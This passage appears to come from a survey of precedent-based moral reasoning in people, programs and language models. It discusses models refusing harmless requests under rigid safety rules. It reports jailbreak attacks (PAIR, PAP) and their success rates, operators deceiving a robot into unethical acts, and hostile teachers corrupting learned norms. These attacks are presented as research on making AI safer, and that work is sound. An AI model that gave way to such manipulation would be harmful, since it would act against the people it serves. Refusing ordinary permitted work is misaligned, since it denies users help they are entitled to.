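1. Diverting the train has two separate effects. It saves the people on the main track and kills the person on the side track. If the train stopped before reaching that person, the others would still live, so it is possible to think about the rescue without the death.
2. In Push, the death is what brings about the rescue. It is possible to think about the death without the rescue, but not the other way round.
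3. Judging Push draws attention to the path from action to death. Switch contains such a path too, so people can map one onto the other, and diverting the train starts to look like killing.
4. Judging Switch draws attention to a path from action to rescue that doesn't pass through a death. Push has no such path, so there is nothing to map it onto.

Wiegmann and Waldmann found that a dilemma people view more favourably than Switch also changes their judgement of Switch. The main rival explanation cannot account for this, although it would also produce a one-way effect. On that explanation, Push provokes a strong aversion that lingers and affects the next judgement, whereas Switch provokes only calm calculation.

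*Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that philosophers are also subject to such effects, and a larger study by the same researchers, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, confirmed it. The larger study had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed Push or Drop, a similar case in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating if Switch came first, and 56% did if it came second. Some participants had to wait and were told to consider other versions of each case. They took about twice as long to answer, but the order affected them just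 as much.

Some measures were more stable. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, but the later study did not reproduce this. In *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, Faiciuc (2025) gave 179 people the bridge dilemma repeatedly while raising and lowering the number of lives at stake. Most never changed their answer, but about a quarter did, either at some threshold number of lives or depending on the sequence.

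These mistakes could provide a stricter test of a program than agreement with majorities. A program that judged as people do would be influenced by Push when judging Switch, but not by Switch when judging Push. Blass and Forbus put the stored cases in random order and averaged the results, so their test could not reveal an effect of order. Their program also never gave a wrong answer, so it is a less realistic model of people, though it reasons better than most of them.

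### From cases to principles

Comparing two cases can also lead people to a principle. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren and Bazerman, 2017) describes an experiment with 300 people. One group could divert a train to save three workers at the cost of one. Another could drop a man in front of a train to save five. A third group faced both emergencies at once and had time to act in only one.

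| Group | Drop the man | Divert the train | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop only | 41% | – | 59% |
| Divert only | – | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| Both at once | 45% | 18.1% | 37.2% |

Much of the fall from 75.5% to 18.1% could have happened without anyone changing their mind. Someone who accepts both actions will divert the train if that is the only option, and drop the man if that saves more people. If everyone who would drop the man would also divert the train, and nobody changed their mind, then 41% would choose to drop him and 34.5% would still divert. The actual figure of 18.1% is about half of that, so seeing the cases together seems to have removed roughly half of the support for treating them differently.

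Barak-Corren and Bazerman think people who have to compare the cases look for a principle they can put into words. "Save the most lives" supports dropping the man, and "do no harm" supports doing nothing. The doctrine of double effect supports diverting the train, but few people can state it. If they are right, people may arrive at a rule by comparing cases, and the rule then determines the verdict.

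A single case can also weaken a rule. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, asked people whether it would be right to take one patient's organs to save five others. Nearly everyone rejects this. Participants then agreed less than a control group did with the principle that one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". The difference was still there six hours later, although only 67 of the 195 participants returned for the later test. In a second experiment, some people rated the principle only after the delay, and the case still had an effect.

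Horne and colleagues doubt that these people were remembering the organ case, because people rarely recall a relevant case without a surface reminder. They think the participants had revised their belief earlier, when they read that case. They acknowledge, however, that some people may not have realised at first that "whatever means necessary" included killing. Those people would have learned what the principle implied and might not have changed their moral views.

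The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe an everyday version of this process, which they call consistency reasoning. Someone points out that you have judged two similar cases differently, and you have to either find a relevant difference or change one of the verdicts. This uses analogy to test judgements that people already hold, whereas MoralDM uses it to produce new ones. The evidence that comparisons can influence people when others present them is much stronger than the evidence that people search their memories for a precedent whenever they face a dilemma.

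### Does speed point to analogy?

Blass and Forbus offer another reason to think that people use analogy. People can often say at once whether an action is wrong, and think of reasons afterwards. Working out a verdict from first principles should be slower and more deliberate. Analogical reasoning can be unconscious, so it seems a better explanation for these quick judgments.

The argument rules out only slow, conscious deduction, and analogy is one of several faster processes. People who have thoroughly learned a rule can apply it without thinking, as they do with the grammar of their own language. Emotion is also fast. Blass and Forbus cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt on the speed of moral judgement, but Haidt credits feelings and intuitions, which he says drive moral reasoning "just as surely as a dog wags its tail" (quoted in Stanley, 2019).

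People may also imagine the action. An article in The Jury Expert suggests that someone who considers pushing an old lady to her death may imagine doing it and recoil. Imagining the consequences could also be quick, but consequences alone cannot explain why people judge the two restaurant bomb stories differently.

People's sensitivity to the structure of a dilemma doesn't show whether they settle it by analogy either. Waldmann, Wiegmann and Nagel (2017), in *Causal models mediate moral inferences*, argue that the causal relations in a situation affect moral judgement by shifting attention between the victims. This shift could happen the first time someone hears about a runaway train, when they have no earlier case to compare it with.

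The argument from speed also fits poorly with what researchers know about memory. Quick recall favours surface similarity, so a person who knew one of the restaurant stories should tend to recall it on hearing the other and copy the wrong verdict. Blass and Forbus avoid this problem by searching generalisations rather than single cases. People may well do the same, but a generalisation that has lost nearly all the details of its cases is hard to distinguish from a learned rule.

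People may also follow moral norms when they stop to think. In *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (2025), Kara-Yakoubian reports on a study in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but didn't change their sensitivity to consequences. The philosophers who took twice as long over the trolley problem showed the same transfer between cases as those who answered quickly. Analogy may contribute to both fast and slow judgements, in which case the speed of a judgement is weak evidence of whether someone used analogy to reach it.

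A better experiment would teach two groups the same rule and give only one of them a memorable case that illustrates it. If that group used the case, its verdicts on new dilemmas should depend on how well each one aligns with the case, even when the rule applies equally to all of them. Dehghani's comparison of Iranians and Americans comes close to this, but the groups differed in much more than the stories they knew.

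### Should a robot judge as people do?

Blass and Forbus argue that machines will have to learn and reason about morality as people do before we can trust them in high-stakes situations, such as driving on a motorway. There are two good reasons to want robots to reason somewhat like us. If a robot medic weighs cases roughly as a nurse would, she can guess what it is about to do and intervene if necessary. And if it explains its choice by describing an earlier rescue, she can point out how the current one differs.

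But neither benefit requires the robot to reach its verdicts by a human process. It could compare the new case with ten thousand precedents, which no nurse could do, and still explain itself by describing the best one. Copying the human process too closely could even make the robot harder to predict. If two identical robots copied the effect of order, they might treat the same patients differently because one had considered a case like Push that morning, and the nurse would have no way of knowing.

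Designers therefore have to decide which features of human judgement to copy. The effect of order is clearly a mistake, since the right way to treat a patient doesn't depend on which story the medic heard first. It is less clear whether the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect is a mistake or an insight. Many of Barak-Corren and Bazerman's participants seem to have dropped it when they saw the two cases together, but perhaps only because they couldn't put it into words. Designers who treat the distinction as a bias might leave out something that matters.

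A robot that makes moral decisions like people also has to make them like some people in particular. If its case base included the story of Pourya Vali, a robot might deliberately lose a match to help an opponent who needed the money. Most of the Iranian students would have approved, but nearly all the Americans would have told it to win.

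## Language models that reason from precedents

Before MoralDM could use the story of the famine convoy, someone had to rewrite it in short sentences, which a program then turned into logic. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can read the story as originally written. Cases can therefore stay in ordinary prose, and a hospital could use its existing incident reports as a case base.

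Comparisons between cases are harder to inspect when a language model makes them. The Structure-Mapping Engine lists which people it has paired across the two cases, and under the reason model anyone can check whether the reason for a precedent is present in the new case. A language model can also explain its comparison, but it generates that explanation as more text, which may not describe what produced the verdict.

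Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, describe a simple system of this kind, which works in three steps:

1. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It retrieves the past cases whose lists are closest to that of the new case.
2. A language model, or a person, marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applicable.
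3. The system bases its decision on the verdicts of the cases marked as precedents.

Chen and Zhang used precedents to predict which comments three Reddit communities would remove and how toxic two groups of people would find social media posts. For four of the five groups, decisions based on precedents matched the group's own judgements significantly more often than decisions based on written guidelines. With language models, the improvement was 21 to 33 percentage points. The improvement appeared only when the precedents were binding, meaning that nobody could set them aside at the last step.

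The second step records which cases are relevant but not why, to save work. If a robot medic used this system, an auditor could see that it had relied on the lifeguard's rescue, but not whether the swimmer's danger or some irrelevant detail had made the two cases seem alike.

### Written rules and worked cases

Researchers have also compared rules with cases as ways to make chatbots safe. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason through a detailed safety policy before it answers. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, suspected that long lists of rules make models too rigid. For example, an instructor might ask for code that students can use to attack a simple website he set up for the class. A model with a rule against helping with any cyberattack would probably refuse, although the exercise is harmless.

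The first experiment gave models instructions without training them. Each model received no safety instructions, a long list of rules covering twelve kinds of hazard, or a short general rule with some worked cases. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded under an attack called PAIR, which keeps rewriting a request until the model complies.

| Model | No instructions | Long rules | Short rule and cases |
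|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 44.4 | 78.3 | 72.2 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 33.6 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Deepthought-8B | 84.0 | 55.8 | 48.4 |

The cases worked better than the long rules for every model, but both LLaMA models did worse with either than with no instructions. The long rules also made all three models less helpful with harmless requests. One such request was about how to eliminate jobs at a company, and the word "eliminate" may have triggered a rule about violence.

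In this comparison, the instructions with cases also had a much shorter rule. Jin and colleagues didn't test the short rule alone, so it is unclear how much the cases contributed.

Next, they trained two of the models on 500 examples of written reasoning about harmful requests. Cases again worked better than rules. Under PAIR, 30.5% of harmful requests succeeded against LLaMA-3-8B after training with cases and 38.0% after training with rules. For Deepthought-8B, the difference was only about one percentage point. Training Deepthought-8B to refuse without any reasoning protected it much better against PAIR but also made it refuse many harmless requests.

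Their final method, case-augmented deliberative alignment, uses reinforcement learning:

1. The training program picks one of 500 harmful requests.
2. The model receives the request along with the short rule and some cases about the same kind of hazard. It writes out its reasoning and then an answer.
3. The program scores the result. Complying earns −1, refusing without any reasoning earns 0, and refusing with reasoning earns 1.
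4. The program adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The model generates its own reasoning, so nobody has to write or filter examples of it. The percentages below are results on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and XSTest, a benchmark of harmless ones. PAP is an attack that uses persuasion.

| | LLaMA-3-8B before | LLaMA-3-8B after | Deepthought-8B before | Deepthought-8B after |
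|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 0.6 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| Complies under PAIR | 44.4 | 20.4 | 84.0 | 76.2 |
| Complies under PAP | 19.4 | 8.1 | 48.7 | 23.0 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 12.0 | 10.9 | 11.2 | 8.8 |

Two other sets of harmful requests gave similar results, and the models' scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. These are real improvements, although PAIR still succeeded against Deepthought-8B three times out of four. No model went through the same reinforcement learning with the long rules instead of the cases, so the improvement may come more from the reinforcement learning than from the cases. The scoring also gives full marks to any reasoning before a refusal, so it doesn't reward a model for comparing a request well with a past case, though Jin and colleagues found the reasoning generally sound.

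The study tests answers to user requests, not robot dilemmas. Refusing was the right response to every request in the training set, but a medic that refuses to choose between Adams and Baker leaves both men untreated.

### Building a collection of cases

A robot that relies on past cases needs a good supply of them, and real incidents may not cover the differences that matter. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose a way to fill the gaps. They tried out parts of it on how a chatbot should respond when people ask for legal advice.

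1. **Seed cases.** The researchers collected 33 questions, many of them from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what legal strategy to adopt.
2. **Dimensions.** In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which of five kinds of response would be appropriate, ranging from a warning to specific advice, and which facts affected their choice. For the game company, these included whether children play the games and whether the advertisers also collect data.
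3. **Variants.** GPT-4 rewrites a seed case along one dimension. In the three variants about advertisers, they collect no data, collect it for themselves, or share it with the company.
4. **Judgements.** Members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each response would be. They can also correct variants that make no sense.

A language model could extend the motorway case by the same method, writing versions in which the driver would die one minute, ten minutes or an hour before the passenger and leaving everything else unchanged. People's verdicts would show how large the difference has to be before it outweighs the passenger's better chances.

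Varying one dimension at a time keeps the number of cases small, but it can't show how dimensions interact. For example, a difference in urgency might matter much more between two adults than between an adult and a child. Testing every combination would reveal such interactions, but five dimensions with three values each already produce 243 cases to judge.

### Cases alongside principles

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) argues that AI developers have the same problem as lawmakers, who must write general rules to guide judges in situations that nobody foresaw. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, trains a model on a list of written principles. If one principle is to be fair, the model has to rely on how people used the word "fair" in its training data, and its developers can't easily predict what it will do in a new situation. Examples of fair decisions would make the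 word's meaning more definite, much as the engineers' ethics board did for "safety".

Caputo wants to use cases alongside principles. Any two cases are alike in countless ways, so a set of cases doesn't determine how a model will apply them to a new one, which is the relevance objection again. He suggests that people choose principles, a language model generates cases that involve those principles, and the people then decide the cases. When people who chose different principles agree about a case, they have what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement, and the model can treat their verdict as a fixed point. Higher principles, such as protection for minorities, would help the model when other principles conflict.

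He also criticises how Feng and colleagues use experts. If experts choose the dimensions, the variants explore only differences that the experts already consider important, and other people's concerns may never come up. Caputo would instead let the language model vary the cases freely and see which differences affect people's decisions. This might well reveal differences that the experts missed. But the model's training data would influence which variants it produced, so the model's bias might simply replace the experts'. Caputo, who has since begun working with the case-repository team, says that his proposals need experiments. When he wrote the essay, nobody had yet used the repository to train a language model.

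Some evidence also supports using written principles, and Caputo reports part of it. Sandipan Kundu and colleagues trained a model on one very general principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. The model detected harmfulness better than one trained on human feedback, although it had no cases to explain the principle. More specific principles gave the researchers better control over particular kinds of behaviour. Making a vague principle more precise may therefore be enough, without a case base. However, Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a general principle leaves the AI system to interpret it, and that the interpretation will depend on culture and language.

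A short list is also easier for the public to discuss. In one project, Anthropic gathered suggestions from a thousand people and reduced them to 75 principles. A model trained on these principles performed as well as one trained on the company's own list and was less biased. People can read 75 principles in a few minutes, but few would check thousands of cases, so a prejudiced verdict among them could easily go unnoticed.

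That is a good reason to write down the rules a robot must never break, but a weaker reason to rely on principles when a choice depends on degree, such as how urgently Adams needs help and how likely Baker is to survive. People could agree on the words "consider both urgency and the chance of survival" and still expect the robot to make opposite choices.

### Leaving the verdict to a formal method

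One way to keep the reasoning open to inspection is to have language models read the cases and use a formal method to decide them. In *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented credit card applications.

The formal method treats each past case as an argument. It begins with a default verdict, which past cases can overturn. A case can also overturn another case with the opposite verdict, provided it has all the factors of that case and at least one more. A past case drops out if it has any factor that the new case lacks. Suppose there are two past cases:

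- Case 1: limited credit history. The bank rejected the application.
- Case 2: limited credit history, insufficient income, and a long and stable employment history. The bank approved the application.

A new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. Case 2 does not apply because she lacks two of its factors. Nothing overturns Case 1, so the method rejects her application even if the default is approval. If she also had an insufficient income and stable employment, Case 2 would apply and overturn Case 1, and the method would approve her application.

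In earlier versions, someone had to list the factors in every past case. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues instead leave each past case in prose and assign a language model to it. The model decides whether the new case's factors cover the past case's description and, if they do, extracts the factors from that description for the formal method. The new case must still be given as a list of factors.

The researchers used ten possible factors and 50 test sets, each with ten past cases and five new ones. For comparison, they also gave a language model all the past cases in one prompt and asked for the outcome, with or without instructions on how to argue. They counted an answer as correct if it matched what the formal method would have concluded from perfectly encoded cases, so the test doesn't measure whether the lending decisions were sensible. The table gives the results for GPT-4o when the default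 was rejection.

| Factors in the new case | Share of past cases expected to be relevant | Correct, better single prompt | Correct, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 64% | 24% |
| 7 | 13% | 66% | 42% |
| 8 | 25% | 52% | 74% |
| 9 | 50% | 36% | 84% |
| 10 | 100% | 28% | 98% |

When the default was approval, the combined method also did better with eight or more factors, but by a smaller margin. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the other model in the study, showed much the same pattern.

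Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that formal reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows, but the second column suggests another explanation. The language models tended to accept past cases that were not relevant. When the new case has all ten factors, every past case is relevant, so the models can't make that mistake. With six factors, there is about an even chance that none of the ten past cases is relevant, and accepting even one can then overturn a correct default. This may be why the combined method did worse than tossing a coin.

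A robot's case base would probably resemble the top row of the table, since most stored emergencies have little to do with the current one. The formal method at least makes mistakes easier to trace, because an engineer can see which case the language model wrongly accepted.

### Structure and surface in language models

Deciding whether a past case is relevant depends partly on looking beyond its superficial details. Early language models did not do this reliably. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or exceeded people on several kinds of analogy, including letter-string puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then changed the order of the alphabet in such puzzles. People still did well, but GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse, which suggested that the models had relied on familiar sequences.

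The best newer models can solve letter puzzles that use a scrambled alphabet. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 1,200 puzzles each. For example, if the alphabet begins m, q, a, t, z, the letter after m, q, a is t. GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the puzzles with neighbouring letters and 97% of those with letters two places apart. GLM-5.3 solved 59% and 30%, the latter below the 51.5% that people scored in an earlier study. A designer therefore can't assume that a model reasons well by analogy just because it is recent.

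Stories are closer to moral precedents. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short stories that each illustrate a proverb. A model read one story and scored 20 others by how closely they paralleled it. The true parallels illustrated the same proverb, sometimes with quite different characters and settings, while some of the false ones resembled the story only on the surface. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked a true parallel above a false one 89% of the time. Two small Llama models did so 45% and 49% of the time, no better than chance.

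Recognising that two cases share a theme is still easier than knowing whether the verdict in one applies to the other. The lifeguard who went to the swimmer in greater danger and the surgeon who passed over the worst casualty could both illustrate a proverb about doing what one can, but the two cases support opposite choices for the medic.

### How past verdicts affect new ones

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested directly whether verdicts transfer from past cases to new ones, though with refunds and insurance claims rather than moral dilemmas. For each of 65 borderline requests, they wrote near-copies, some of which deserved approval under the written policy and others denial. They then had a model decide each original request while it was shown three of these copies, and they varied the decisions recorded for the copies.

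In one request, a guest wants a refund from Airbnb because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. Without precedents, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved it in three of six attempts. The researchers then added three cases that deserved denial, including one in which the guests had left the hot tap running for an hour. The model never approved the new request when all three cases were recorded as denied, and always approved it when all three were recorded as approved.

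The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the borderline requests overall. Without precedents, it approved 51.5% of the time.

| What the three past cases deserved | Recorded as approved | No decision recorded | Recorded as denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 40.0% | 34.6% | 6.4% |
| Denial | 76.7% | 58.5% | 32.1% |

*A fortiori* reasoning requires some of this. If Airbnb gave a refund to guests who had used up the hot water themselves, a guest with a small water tank has a stronger claim. But denying a weak claim implies nothing about a stronger one, and such denials still reduced approvals from 58.5% to 32.1%. Here the model seems to have copied the verdict regardless of what it implied.

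The facts of the past cases affected DeepSeek's judgments even when no decisions were recorded. It approved fewer requests next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved denial. For example, ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience beside a flat with no running water. Yao and colleagues suggest that the strong cases either show the model what the new one lacks or lead it to apply a stricter standard for approval. All six Claude and GPT models they tested showed the same effect, by 13 to 41 percentage points.

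The models differed more in how far they followed recorded decisions. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna clearly followed them, whereas the researchers detected no such tendency in the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers also warned DeepSeek in its instructions that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria. This only partly reduced the effect of the recorded decisions, from 39 points to 22.

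The most worrying result for anyone who wants a robot to consult precedents is that even correctly decided ones can lower a model's agreement with human judges. When a keyword search supplied such cases, Opus agreed with the judges 20 points less often than it did without precedents, and Sol 15 points less often. The requests were unusually close calls, and the search nearly always found near-copies of them, so ordinary records might lower agreement less. Sol had also agreed with the judges 95% of the time without precedents, which left little room for improvement. Chen and Zhang's precedents probably helped because they contained a particular community's unwritten standards, which the model lacked. A robot should perhaps consult past cases only when its rules leave a question open, as the original proposal recommends.

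### Consistency across matched moral cases

To treat like cases alike, a model has to recognise the same moral problem in different words. Van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this on everyday conflicts with four older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Small changes of wording reversed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range of how often the models changed their verdicts on identical text. Retelling the conflict from another point of view reversed 24.3%. If newer models share this weakness, a case base of incident reports could support different verdicts depending on whether the nurse or the patient wrote them.

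Other studies of older or smaller models found similar results. *MAEBE* (Erisken and colleagues, 2025) reversed the wording of moral statements and the answer scale together, so that a consistent model would give equivalent answers. Most models' answers shifted, and groups of models that discussed the questions were no more consistent. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) asked three small open models to reason within a single ethical theory and found contradictions in up to 78% of the answer pairs it compared. It used few scenarios, and some of the contradictions may reflect real differences between the questions, which raised slightly different moral tensions.

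A newer test changes a morally relevant fact by degrees. In one scenario from *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), a model decides whether to recommend a more expensive smart-home product, and the extra cost rises over five levels. Claude Sonnet recommended it 96% of the time at the first level and 2% at the fifth, as one would expect from a seller who cares about the customer. GPT-5.4 recommended it less often at each level up to the fourth, then more often at the fifth. That is hard to justify, because a higher price only makes the purchase worse for the customer. Llama and Mistral hardly changed their answers, so they were consistent only by ignoring a fact that should have mattered.

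Making a model more consistent can make it worse in other ways. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to argue about moral questions. Before the training, changing the order of the options reversed 14.3% of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas, and afterward it reversed 6.6%. But the model also became more likely to accept a user's framing of a situation (7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%) and did slightly worse on a test about fables. Putting four carefully chosen worked examples in the prompt made the untrained model about as consistent, but it then accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts.

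A better test of how models use precedents would use dilemmas with the same moral structure in different settings. *CORDA* (2026) provides 90 dilemmas designed partly for this purpose, set in places such as an overcrowded lifeboat and a veterinary clinic. Researchers could give a model the lifeboat case and its verdict, then check whether the model's verdict on the clinic case changed for the right reason.

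### From chatbots to robots

None of these studies describes a robot that uses a language model to look up moral precedents before acting. A designer could build one from existing parts but would face two new difficulties.

The first is that a chatbot receives its case in words, whereas a robot has to describe the scene for itself. If its description leaves out the chest wound that will reopen when the robot moves away, even an excellent comparison with past cases will go wrong.

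Language models can also be too slow. GPT-5.4 took about 11 seconds on average to solve one of Long and colleagues' letter puzzles at its most accurate setting, and GLM-5.3 took 64. A medic can probably take 11 seconds to choose between two bleeding soldiers, but a self-driving car can't take that long to decide whether to swerve.

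## How analogical verdicts go wrong and how to detect it

A robot that has to describe the scene for itself can make its first mistake before it looks at any precedent. Suppose a hospital robot is delivering linen when it comes across a patient lying on the corridor floor. It should stop and call a nurse. Its case base contains a good precedent, in which another robot did this for a visitor who had fainted, and reviewers approved. The decision could still go wrong in several ways:

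| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| The robot misdescribes the situation | It takes the man, who is wearing a white gown, for a bag of laundry. |
| It retrieves the wrong case | It finds a case from the same corridor, in which a robot rightly drove round a patient doing exercises on the floor. |
| It misses a disanalogy, a relevant difference that blocks the transfer of a verdict | This time it is carrying blood that a surgeon needs at once. It waits for the nurse, as the other robot did, when it should call her and drive on. |
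| The stored verdict is wrong | It follows a case in which a robot drove past a man on the floor. Reviewers approved because they assumed he was drunk, but he had had a stroke. |
| No case is close enough, and it answers anyway | Its case base has nothing about people on floors. The nearest case is about an abandoned trolley, so it drives round the man. |

In four of these examples the robot drives past someone who needs help, so its behaviour alone doesn't show what went wrong. An engineer can find out by replaying the decision and correcting one step at a time. She first gives the robot an accurate description of the scene. If it now stops, the fault was in the description. If not, she gives it the case of the visitor who fainted. If that works and the case was already in the case base, the robot failed to retrieve it. If the robot still gets the answer wrong, she looks for a difference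 it ignored. She also has to check the verdict of any precedent it relied on. To do this, she needs a record of the description, the retrieved cases and the comparison between them.

### Good reasoning from bad input

Briggs argues in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012) that even a perfect ethical reasoner would misbehave if it received the wrong input. He imagines a robot whose only rule is never to knock down a tower of drinks cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down someone else's tower. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight. It drives into the cans because nobody has told it that this would knock them over.

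A designer can add that fact, but the red tower might also be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might topple into it. A robot that checked every possible consequence would never act. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences matter without checking them all.

The operator can also lie. One of Briggs's imaginary robots believes whatever it hears, so the operator tells it that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green. Another trusts its own sensors but believes the operator's false claim that the owner has given the tower away. A third stops believing anyone who gives it an unethical order. The operator cannot trick this one, but it also won't believe an honest user who forgot which tower was which and tries to explain the mistake. Briggs suggests that the robot should ask what the operator knows and intends, but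 he doesn't claim this is a full solution.

Past cases would not have kept these robots from being fooled, and might have made them easier to fool. Someone who knows the precedents can describe a situation so that it matches the one he wants. For example, he could get the hospital robot to leave the man on the floor just by saying that the man is doing his exercises.

A precedent can help expose a bad description, though, if the robot checks the candidate inferences. Suppose the visitor who fainted didn't answer when the robot spoke to her. The Structure-Mapping Engine would infer that the man on the floor won't answer either. The robot can check this by speaking to him.

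### Tailorability

A program can also reach the right verdict merely because its designers, often without realising it, described the cases in a way that made the analogy succeed. Researchers call this problem tailorability, which Forbus and colleagues define as the degree to which a model's results depend on choices of representation that no theory settles.

For example, a designer who wants the lifeguard's rescue to match the medic's can describe both the swimmer and Adams as "in greater danger". The description is accurate, but she chose it knowing which verdict she wanted. The similarity then looks like the program's output, although she put it there through her choice of words.

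Forbus and colleagues think the best remedy is to use descriptions that the modeller didn't write. These can come from another institution or from another program that generates them from text or sketches. The same descriptions should also work for other tasks, since one that a modeller has tailored to a single task may fail on others. Finally, the analogy program should be part of a larger system whose other components supply its input and use its output.

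Licato, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2015) write in *How Models of Creativity and Analogy Need to Answer the Tailorability Concern* that the criticism applies to every existing analogical system. They note that nobody had specified what a system must do to answer it, and they propose an informal definition of success, with guidelines. Their approach relies on large databases of general knowledge, such as Cyc and DBpedia, which have the advantage that their builders could not have known which analogies a later researcher would want. They consider an exemption for programs that model human psychology, which may need to reproduce people's bad analogies, but this exemption would not cover a robot medic.

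These remedies reduce the problem but don't remove it. MoralDM used a language program, yet its researchers still wrote the logic for some stories by hand. Designers can also add whatever facts they need to a large database. An easy extra check is to have several people encode the same cases without knowing which verdict the designers want. If the robot's answer depends on who encoded the cases, the analogy succeeded partly because of the encoder's choices.

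### Hostile teachers

Even careful designers cannot control what other people later teach a robot. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users. It soon began posting racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft took it down within a day.

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that a system that takes all its norms from other people is right only by luck, because it would have learned the opposite just as readily from worse teachers. His dissertation, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), uses the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's example of Gullible Joe, who believes whatever he hears and whose friends tell him as a joke that the moon is made of cheese. Even if they were right, Joe wouldn't know it, since he would have believed them whatever they said. Joe could check by examining the moon, but a robot has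 no sensor that can detect that harming people is wrong. Olson concludes that a robot needs a few moral axioms, basic norms that teaching cannot override.

*Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) tested this defence. Its program learns from general statements, such as "you should not smoke in a house", rather than from decided cases, but hostile teachers could corrupt a case base in much the same way. Four of the program's five axioms forbid harming others, treating them unfairly, restricting their freedom and blocking their access to resources. The fifth requires helping others.

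The program first tries to deduce a verdict from the axioms and its general knowledge. For example, it rejects kicking dogs, however many teachers recommend it, because a dog is an agent, kicking an agent harms it, and harming agents is forbidden. The program follows its teachers only if it cannot deduce a verdict.

Olson and Forbus took short descriptions of bad behaviour from studies of moral development. Of these, 34 were about morality, such as hitting people, and 75 were about conventions, such as eating with one's fingers. They then taught the program the norms of an "Inverted World", where every verdict is reversed. The program should reject the reversed moral norms but learn the reversed conventions, since a society could reasonably choose either way of eating.

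| | Without axioms | With axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on moral questions that depend on a prohibition | 0 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Correct on moral questions that depend on an obligation | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Learned the reversed convention | 75 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

The exception among the conventions was talking back to a teacher, which the program classed as harm.

The program did badly on obligations because it could not deduce specific duties from general ones. A ban on harm forbids every way of harming, including kicking, but a general duty to help doesn't imply a duty to help in every possible way. The program therefore could not deduce that it must help an injured person, and hostile teachers could teach it not to. Olson and Forbus suggest writing more specific obligations. Alternatively, the program could reason about omissions, since leaving an unconscious person in the street leads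 to harm, which the axioms already forbid.

The program's perfect score on prohibitions is also weaker evidence than it looks. The version without axioms was bound to score zero, because it accepts whatever it is taught. Where the original studies differed on whether an act was moral or conventional, the researchers changed the labels to fit the axioms. For the version in his dissertation, Olson added 120 facts and 20 rules to an existing database, including a rule that classes banishing someone because of a disability as discrimination. This is another case of tailorability, even though the program uses a large general database. The experiment shows that axioms can block hostile teaching if the program has the knowledge to connect an act with an axiom, but not how often it would have that knowledge in situations nobody prepared it for.

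A cleverer attacker would teach the program false facts and leave its norms unchanged. If the program learned that kicking doesn't hurt dogs, the axiom against harm would no longer rule out kicking them.

### Who chooses the axioms, and what if they conflict?

The 2025 version has seven axioms, with new bans on lying and breaking agreements, and gets the same scores. Olson raises the objection that the axioms also come from people, so the robot just trusts its designers more than its later teachers. He replies that a small set of very abstract axioms depends less on the outlook of any one society. He adds that the designers should choose the axioms behind what John Rawls called a veil of ignorance, as if they didn't know which position in society they would occupy. Olson admits that this reply may weaken the objection without fully answering it.

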